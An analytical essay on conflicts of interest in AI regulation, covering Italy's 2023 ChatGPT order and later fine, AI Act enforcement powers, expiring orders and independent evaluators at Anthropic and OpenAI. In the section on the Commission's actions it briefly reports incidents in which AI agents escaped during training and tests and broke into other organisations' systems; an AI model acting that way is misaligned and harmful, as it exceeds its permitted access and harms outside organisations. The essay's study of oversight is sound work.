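The deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called the order disproportionate, arguing that almost every online service has privacy problems. The lawyer Carlo Blengino made a narrower objection in a mailing list message that Benedetto (2023) quoted. He wrote that the order relied on an emergency too pressing for the board to meet, but that Stanzione had not said what the emergency was.

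Blengino's point is hard to answer. The bug prompted the investigation, but the four suspected violations concerned how ChatGPT had normally worked since its launch four months earlier. The board met nine days after the order. A defender could say that the number of users was growing quickly and that each extra week exposed more children and more data. That is a good reason for acting soon, but it doesn't explain why the other three board members couldn't have joined a call before the order was issued.

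The best argument for the order is its results. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits it with producing a privacy notice, a training opt-out and an age check within weeks, and doubts that OpenAI would have made these changes voluntarily. Nobody knows whether a formal warning with the same deadline would have worked as well. Within four days OpenAI did offer to talk, but by then it had lost its Italian users.

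### Independent of ministers, but not of its own decisions

Salvini could criticise the order but could not lift it. Each chamber of Italy's parliament elects two of the Garante's four members for a single seven-year term, and the members choose their own president. Since they cannot serve again, they have no need to please politicians to win a second term. The GDPR forbids them to take instructions (Article 52) and allows their dismissal only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job (Article 53). The board had nonetheless shrunk to three members by July 2026, according to its annual report, Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull’attività 2025* (2026).

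The authority's money comes mainly from a dedicated fund in the state budget. Under Italy's privacy code, half of each year's fines also goes back to that fund, to pay for inspections, public information and other work under the GDPR. The Garante collected more than €37 million in fines in 2025, so its share would be about €18.5 million. No member keeps any of this money, but the authority has the same kind of financial conflict as the mayor in *Ward*. The conflict affects only fines, so it did not apply to the order of March 2023, which brought in no money.

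Officials who are independent of ministers still face a conflict of interest when they judge their own decisions. Stanzione issued the order and then acted as rapporteur, the member who presents a case to the board, when the board decided how to lift it. The same four people ratified the order, set the conditions for lifting it and, in November 2024, ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

They also judged whether OpenAI had obeyed them. For the publicity campaign, OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers, arranged an interview with its chief technology officer and proposed an educational video. The order required OpenAI to agree the content with the Garante beforehand, and the Garante objected that it had not done so. The Garante later described OpenAI's further plans for newspapers and television as below expectations, and eventually fined the company partly for failing to carry out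 the campaign. The requirement for prior agreement was clear, so the finding that OpenAI had breached it was probably sound. Whether a campaign is good enough is much more a matter of opinion, and the Garante was judging a campaign that it had itself demanded.

### The fine and the Rome court

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Besides the earlier campaign, the fine covered OpenAI's failure to report the March 2023 data breach to the Garante, training without a legal basis, poor information for users and the lack of age checks. The Garante also ordered a new six-month publicity campaign. OpenAI called the fine excessive and said it was far more than the company had earned in Italy at the time, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026). The Cross-Border Data Forum article also questioned the amount, which was close to the €20 million penalty for Clearview AI, a company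 notorious for mass facial recognition, but described the violations themselves as hard to dispute.

OpenAI sued, and in March 2025 a Rome court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later the court annulled the whole decision. Judge Damiana Colla based the judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) on which country's authority had the right to decide, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law or the fine was too high.

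Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main European base in one country answers chiefly to that country's authority, even for conduct that affects people elsewhere. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no such base, so every national authority could act. Italy's authority, the Garante, opened a penalty case against OpenAI in January 2024. On 15 February, Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base. The Garante then sent the Irish authority the material on violations it considered still under way, and continued to handle those it considered finished.

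Colla held that it should have sent everything. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless someone has already made a final decision. She added that separating finished violations from continuing ones would force a court to examine the merits before it knew who was entitled to rule on them.

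*Establish, Then Escape*, an article on the European Law Blog, finds this unpersuasive. Ireland's authority gets its power from the company's Irish base, and the conduct ended before that base existed, so possibly nobody can now punish it. The article's example is DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot, which a dozen European authorities were investigating separately. If DeepSeek opened a recognised office in one EU country a month before the first fine, every pending case might collapse. A single judge of first instance issued the judgment, and the Garante could still challenge it at the time, though there is no public sign that it has.

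The one-stop shop also lets a company influence which regulator judges it, since the company can choose where to put its European base. Gujarat's factories had this power more directly, because they chose their own auditors. Ireland hosts many American technology companies, which pay a large part of its taxes, and critics have long accused its regulator of leniency. In 2021, the European Data Protection Board made the regulator raise a planned fine on WhatsApp, which ended up at €225 million. In 2024, though, the regulator persuaded Meta to pause training AI on Europeans' public posts for almost a year, and it went to court to stop X from using such posts for its chatbot Grok.

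Colla mentioned one power that national authorities keep when another country's authority leads a case. Under Article 66 of the GDPR, they can impose urgent provisional measures on their own territory for up to three months. So the Garante could still temporarily restrict ChatGPT if it again found the system dangerous, but Ireland's authority would normally make the final decision. Lawmakers designed this arrangement to coordinate national regulators, but it also separates the official who acts in an emergency from the one who judges the case afterwards.

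OpenAI's lawsuit challenged the fine and the second publicity campaign, both of which the Garante imposed in its November 2024 decision. No court has ruled on whether the March 2023 order was justified.

### What the Commission can do under the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, sole responsibility for supervising general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude (Article 88). The Commission does this through its AI Office. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations (Article 51).

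A case could go through these steps, though the Commission need not take all of them:

1. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level (Article 90). The Commission can also start without one.
2. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91). It must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.
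3. If the answers are insufficient, or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code (Article 92).
4. It can ask the developer to comply with the law, to reduce a serious risk found in testing, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). The Act calls this a request, but ignoring it can lead to a fine. The AI Office may discuss solutions with the developer first, and the Commission can make the developer's promises binding and close the matter.
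5. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). A company with sales of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million.

The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before imposing a fine. For other measures, Article 94 applies the procedure in the EU's product safety rules, which requires the Commission to give exact reasons and allow at least ten working days for a response. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Commission carries out that review itself, as Hegseth did when he reconsidered his exclusion of Anthropic.

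The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, normally within two months, and appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The courts can cancel a fine or change its amount. For a recall, they can only decide whether the Commission acted lawfully, and they usually give it some leeway on complex technical questions. The model normally stays off the market in the meantime unless a judge suspends the measure.

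European law more readily allows one authority to investigate, accuse and punish than American law does, provided that a proper court can review the decision afterwards. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a €6 million fine by Italy's competition authority because judges had been able to review it fully. The US Supreme Court had taken the opposite view in *Ward*, though that was a criminal case. The European reasoning fits the AI Act's fines well but its recalls less well, because courts review recalls more narrowly and a model can become obsolete during the review.

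### Funder and enforcer

The Commission also wants Europe to build more AI. In February 2025 it announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. The AI Office enforces the Act and supports European research and innovation. Henna Virkkunen oversees its work. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives her a title that includes responsibility for "Technological Sovereignty". That policy aims to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology, and most of the advanced models her officials supervise come from American companies.

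This structural conflict resembles the one that led Congress to split the Atomic Energy Commission, but it could bias decisions in either direction. The European Commission might be too lenient with a European developer, such as Mistral in France, because enforcement could damage a company it hopes will succeed. It might be too strict with an American developer, because a restriction could send customers to European competitors. But European businesses also rely on Claude and ChatGPT, and would complain if they lost them.

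American pressure is another reason for leniency. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* notes that proceedings against the two developers could worsen relations with Washington. The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so if it restricted an American model, it would have to deal with any retaliation itself. Outsiders could explain almost any decision by one of these pressures, so they have good reason not to infer a motive from the result.

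The main safeguards are these:

- The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and the commissioners decide collectively, so Virkkunen cannot recall a model on her own.
- Members of the scientific panel must be independent of AI developers and publicly declare their interests (Article 68).
- Fines normally go into the EU's general budget, where they reduce what member states pay in. The Commission doesn't keep a share, as the Garante does.
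- The courts are outside the Commission's control.

The panel is a limited check on the Commission, which chooses the panel's members and does not have to act on its alerts. The Commission also selects the experts who test a model. The safeguards apply to outside scientists and individual commissioners, but the conflict comes from the Commission's own combination of jobs.

The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the Act would have made the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality, though mostly to coordinate national authorities. The final law put the office inside the Commission, which already had staff, money and experience of regulating large technology companies. A new agency would have needed years to hire people who understand these models. The present safeguards do not satisfy Trump and others who accuse the EU of bias against American companies. A similar incident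 at a European developer would be the best test of that accusation, because it would show whether the Commission asked the same questions.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its powers began. One set, about safety and security, went to developers that the Commission has not named. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The second set is some evidence of even-handedness, because anyone could check whether a company had published its summary. Outsiders cannot judge whether the first set was even-handed while the list of recipients is secret.

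In October the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen had called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October, and that the AI Office acted on the panel's advice. There is no public indication that this advice was a formal alert under Article 90.

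The Commission may not have the power to act on these incidents. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market (Article 2), and the agents escaped during training and tests. A Commission official said that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as he said had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg reports another argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. Both are plausible readings of a law that was not written with escaped models in mind. But both also widen the Commission's own powers, so a company would have good reason to ask the EU courts to interpret the law.

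In December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had not publicly restricted, recalled or fined any general-purpose model under the Act.

### What a company can expect

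| | Italy's Garante, 2023 order | European Commission, restriction under the AI Act | US Commerce Department, June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Yes, but not for the urgency | Required | None for why it was necessary |
| Hearing beforehand | No; a video meeting six days later | At least ten working days to reply, unless urgent | No formal hearing |
| Time limit | Lapsed unless the board ratified it within a month; none after that | None in the Act | None |
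| Outside judge | Italian court, if a foreign company sues within 60 days | EU courts, normally within two months | Mostly excluded by law |

On paper, a company is much better protected in Europe, mainly because it can go to court. But a court can take longer to act than an order lasts. In OpenAI's case against the fine, the Rome court took 37 days from scheduling the first hearing to suspending the penalty, while ChatGPT had been unavailable in Italy for only 29 days in 2023. A court might move faster when a product is off the market, but a company that wants to return within weeks will usually do better to negotiate with the authority that issued the order, as OpenAI did. The authority then decides both what the company must change and whether it has changed enough. DeepSeek did not satisfy the Garante, which restricted it in January 2025, and the restriction was still in force more than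 a year later.

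## Ways to put the judgement in other hands

When OpenAI negotiated ChatGPT's return to Italy, the authority that had restricted it also decided whether the company had done enough. Recusal and divestiture would not have helped, because anyone who issues an order gains a stake in having been right. Because somebody has to act quickly, most other remedies let a conflicted official or developer act first and then give a later step to someone else.

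### Thresholds fixed in advance

A government or developer can write down what finding will trigger a restriction, and what will end it, before any particular model is in question. This stops the decision-maker from choosing a standard to suit the case, and it adds no delay in an emergency.

Someone still has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it conceded that the true figure might plausibly exceed two.

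METR, which read the private version, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, a related but different quantity. It put the rate since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. If a threshold of two depended on a measurement like this, a company could honestly report a figure on either side of it. The company would have a reason to choose a figure below the threshold, though nothing shows that Anthropic did so.

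The people who write a threshold may have a stake in it too. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress, and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the bill seemed to make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a company's models. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei replied at length, listing decisions that had hurt the company, such as delaying Mythos and supporting export controls. The June order gave Anthropic both a motive to seek a high threshold and first-hand knowledge of what goes wrong without one.

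A secret threshold restrains officials much less than a public one, because outsiders can't tell whether they applied it. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked President Trump to publish the government's framework for reviewing models (*ARI's Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Even a public threshold covers only the dangers its authors thought of, so officials need some power to act on other dangers, which reintroduces the conflict of interest.

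### Written reasons

Lutnick did not explain in his June letter why the restriction on Fable and Mythos was necessary. A duty to give reasons makes him commit to a justification before he knows how events will turn out, though it does not remove his conflict. American courts reviewing an agency's decision generally consider only the reasons the agency gave at the time, a rule the Supreme Court set in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943).

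Officials can write down a respectable reason that isn't the real one. In 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question before he looked for a reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected his explanation as contrived. The written reason mattered because the judges could compare it with the documents.

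In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed experiments in which people had to justify their decisions. People thought more self-critically when they knew before forming an opinion that they would have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. When they learned this only after committing themselves, they tended to defend what they had already decided. If an official learns only after suspending a model that they must give reasons, the requirement may therefore lead them to defend the decision better without improving the decision itself.

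Writing reasons for a decision takes an official a few hours, and publishing reasons that describe a jailbreak in detail could help attackers. The official can put those details in a secret annex for the reviewers.

### Orders that expire

In the earlier numerical example, an official kept a suspension in force when the chance of harm was 7%, because lifting it would have looked like admitting a mistake. If the order lapses on a set date unless someone else renews it, the official can let it end without appearing to admit one.

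American federal judges work under a similar rule. A temporary restraining order issued without notice to the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days, though the judge can extend it for good cause.

An expiry date achieves little if the official who issued the order can keep renewing it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have continued it for more than four decades. Italy's constitution leaves the decision to parliament, which must turn a government's emergency decree into a statute within 60 days or the decree lapses. Italian governments used to get round this by reissuing expired decrees, until the Constitutional Court largely stopped them in 1996.

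Expiry also gives an official less leverage when the danger is real, because a developer that expects an order to lapse in three weeks may wait instead of fixing the fault.

### A separate fact-finder

Testers who do not answer to the official can settle some of the factual questions behind an order. In June, for example, an outside laboratory could have repeated Anthropic's comparison of Fable with weaker models and published the result.

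When independent testers assess the technical evidence, officials no longer judge that part of their own case. Testing does not settle how much risk to accept, and officials may be tempted to present a finding that a jailbreak works as proof that a ban is worthwhile. The testers need secure jobs, their own budget and the right to publish, none of which the American testing centre had by late 2026. A second laboratory in another country could check their work, but only if both governments agreed to share sensitive details.

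### A court that can see secret evidence

A judge with life tenure who reviews an order to restrict or shut down an AI system has no decision of her own to defend. But governments often say the evidence for a national security order is too sensitive to show the company, which then can't respond to it.

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) offers a partial solution. President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a naval site in Oregon, and the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it. In some British cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and challenges it on behalf of the excluded party. The advocate usually cannot discuss the case with that party after seeing the evidence, which is a serious handicap if only the developer's engineers would spot a technical mistake.

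A secret hearing is a much weaker safeguard when nobody argues the other side. The court that approves American foreign intelligence surveillance normally hears only from the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The judges were independent but relied on the applicants for their facts.

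Courts are also slow, and few judges know how to assess a jailbreak. For export orders, Congress would first have to restore the judicial review it mostly removed in 2018.

### A later inquiry

An inquiry can examine whether an order was wise, while a court usually rules only on whether it was lawful. An inquiry comes too late to help the company, but officials who expect one may be more careful.

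When an outside body makes the judgement, the appointments to it matter most. In November 2002, Congress created a commission to investigate the attacks of 11 September 2001 and gave each party half of its ten seats. President Bush's first choice as chairman, Henry Kissinger, withdrew within weeks rather than disclose his consulting firm's clients. The executive director, Philip Zelikow, had helped with Bush's transition to office and recused himself from that part of the investigation. In Britain, under the Inquiries Act 2005, ministers must not appoint people with a direct interest, but a minister still chooses the chair and sets the terms of reference, even when the inquiry concerns the minister's own department.

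An inquiry's members also know what happened after the official's decision. If no disaster followed a suspension, they may conclude too readily that the danger was never serious. They can guard against this by judging the official on what was known at the time, which is much easier if the official wrote it down then.

### A worked timetable

Several of these remedies fit together. The periods below are illustrative and don't come from any law.

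| Day | Step | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An official suspends the model | A specific report of danger, with a note of who supplied it and what they stand to gain |
| By 3 | The official gives written reasons | The harm feared, why a narrower step would not do, and what would end the order |
| By 10 | Separate testers publish a technical finding | Repeated tests of the fault on this model and on others already on sale |
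| 21 | The order lapses unless a court or panel renews it | The finding, the developer's reply and the effect on customers |

Under this timetable, the Commerce Department would have had to give Anthropic its reasons by 15 June, and the testers would have had to report their finding by 22 June. The order would have lapsed on 3 July. The department actually lifted it on 30 June, so customers might not have got Fable back any sooner, but they would have learned why they had lost it.

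The scheme fails if the threat is real and the panel is slow. Suppose, as before, that the feared outcome would do 1,000 units of harm. A 21-day suspension does the public 100 units of harm, and the feared outcome has a 40% chance of happening in any 21 days when the model is available. The panel needs until day 31, but the order lapses on day 21. Having the model back for those ten days spares the public about 48 units of harm from the suspension but exposes it to about 190 units of expected harm from the model. If the chance were only 7%, the expected harm would be about 33 units, and it would be right to let the order lapse.

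Lawmakers could allow a single ten-day extension when the testers' finding supports the official. This would allow more time when a system appears dangerous without prolonging action based on a weak case. But an official who controlled the testers could get the extension whenever he liked.

The scheme also fails if the panel depends on the official. Suppose half of all suspensions are justified. If an independent panel renews 90% of the justified suspensions and 20% of the others, a suspension it renews has about an 82% chance of being justified. If a panel whose members fear dismissal renews 95% of both kinds, that chance is only 50%, the same as before the review. If outsiders can't tell the two panels apart, the dependent panel's approval makes a doubtful suspension look justified.

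The official could also issue a fresh order on day 22. A rule against this would have to allow a new order when new evidence appears, and someone other than the official should decide whether the evidence is new.

### Illinois's compulsory audits

A company usually knows when a government order restricts it, but a developer can decide to carry on with a risky model without anyone outside knowing there was a decision to make. Checks on developers therefore depend on giving outsiders access to the company.

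In mid-2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315 (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act), also requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A large developer must hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026), starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. California and New York have similar safety laws but don't require an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

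The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. A summary of the audit and a redacted report become public within 30 days, and the results go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. An auditor's finding doesn't itself stop a model, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for each later one.

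Developers choose their auditors and presumably pay them. Factories in Gujarat did the same, and their auditors often reported what the factories wanted. An Illinois auditor may own no shares in the developer and still want to be hired again next year. The conflict-of-interest screening should exclude the worst cases, but it can't remove the incentive the fee creates.

The auditor also checks the developer against a framework that the developer wrote. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reporting to proof that companies' procedures work as intended. This is an improvement, because a company can no longer simply claim to follow its rules, but a company with lenient rules could pass easily.

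The fines are small for companies of this size. $1 million would pay for roughly 14 minutes of the computing Anthropic expects to buy from SpaceXAI. A published report that a developer had broken its own safety rules might worry its customers and investors much more than a fine would.

### California's register and verifiers

California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, and SB 813 covers organisations that assess AI systems. Neither establishes an annual audit like Illinois's. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described his SB 813 as a voluntary framework under which verifiers must have suitable expertise and remain independent of the companies they assess. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the 2025 version of AB 1405 as a way to identify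 reliable auditors in case a later law required audits.

An early version of SB 813 shows how rewarding developers for passing a review can create a new conflict of interest. It offered developers immunity from civil claims for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified (*California Senate Judiciary Committee's SB 813*, 2025). Developers would have had much to gain from a lenient certificate, and certifiers competing for their business would have had a reason to offer one. The people harmed would have borne the losses from a mistaken certification. McNerney's office did not mention immunity when it later listed what the bill would do.

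Critics of AB 1405 argued that California was acting too soon. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that auditors had no objective standards yet, and that a register without them would encourage unreliable audits. The Chamber's members include companies that auditors might examine, but her objection was reasonable, because a state can check whether an auditor owns shares much more easily than whether the auditor can tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

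### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports.

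The accord's signatories did not agree on who would pay the auditor, what the auditor could see or whether anyone could publish the results. They also did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can make its own arrangements. The companies will meet to write the standards themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

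The board committee helps most with conflicts of interest because it gives an auditor someone to report to besides the managers who want to release the model. Its value depends on the directors, who also have duties to the company.

Some important companies did not join the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came to the White House but did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump said he was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not say who would choose the members or what they could do.

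### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, with access like an employee's and the right to publish without editorial control. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites unnamed sources who said both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

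Anthropic and OpenAI later announced more generous terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes OpenAI's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff have, without customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
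| Publication | No veto by Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| If redactions matter | METR can object publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Announced power to stop a model | None | None |

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say that it refused. OpenAI signed similar agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the access fell short of what Altman had promised.

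Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that outsiders with deep access can give the public reasoned conclusions about information the company can't release. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company compares these evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, while admitting the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, whereas METR, an independent evaluator, can only publish its findings.

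In an earlier project at Anthropic, separate from the embedded team, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and concluded that it was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

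Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, which would increase the danger. The argument is reasonable, and the finding was unflattering to a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But Anthropic decided which evidence was dangerous to publish, and that evidence was also valuable to its business. A third party who had seen the full text could have ruled on the redactions.

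Anthropic also has three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. The company said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after its current review. An evaluator that wants to move up a tier has a reason not to displease Anthropic.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic is paying Accenture for evaluation, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will also provide embedded evaluators. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it admitted that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have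 no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without the evaluation fee, but a harsh report could also endanger its partnership with Anthropic.

METR took no payment for its eleven-week assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Other nonprofits have less obvious ties. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donations were unrestricted, and Transluce says it accepts no money that gives a funder editorial control. Still, if much of the donors' wealth is in company shares, a report that hurt the company could leave them with less to give.

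In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many evaluators share funders and staff with each other and with the industry. For example, one METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. Much of the money came from donors worried that AI could cause human extinction, a worry Bak-Coleman considers baseless. Such ties could bias evaluators in either direction. Former colleagues may be too forgiving, and people who joined the field out of fear may see danger too readily. But excluding everyone with these ties would rule out many of the people who know how to test a model.

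Researchers have proposed ways to make outside reviews more demanding. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood and colleagues, 2025) compares options for who conducts a review, what reviewers see, what becomes public and how the findings affect a company's decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels of assurance that range from a short audit of one system to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Deeper access makes deception harder, but an auditor may still go easy on a company to keep it as a client.

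The Gujarat reform suggests a way to deal with that. A state could charge every large developer a levy, use the proceeds to pay auditors a fixed fee, and assign them at random from a register like California's. A second team could then repeat some of the tests. Developers could no longer reward a lenient auditor, though they would still control much of what the auditor saw.

Assigning auditors at random requires many qualified auditors who can move between companies, and developers are resisting this. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR partly because METR's staff may also work for other companies. Developers and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single developer.
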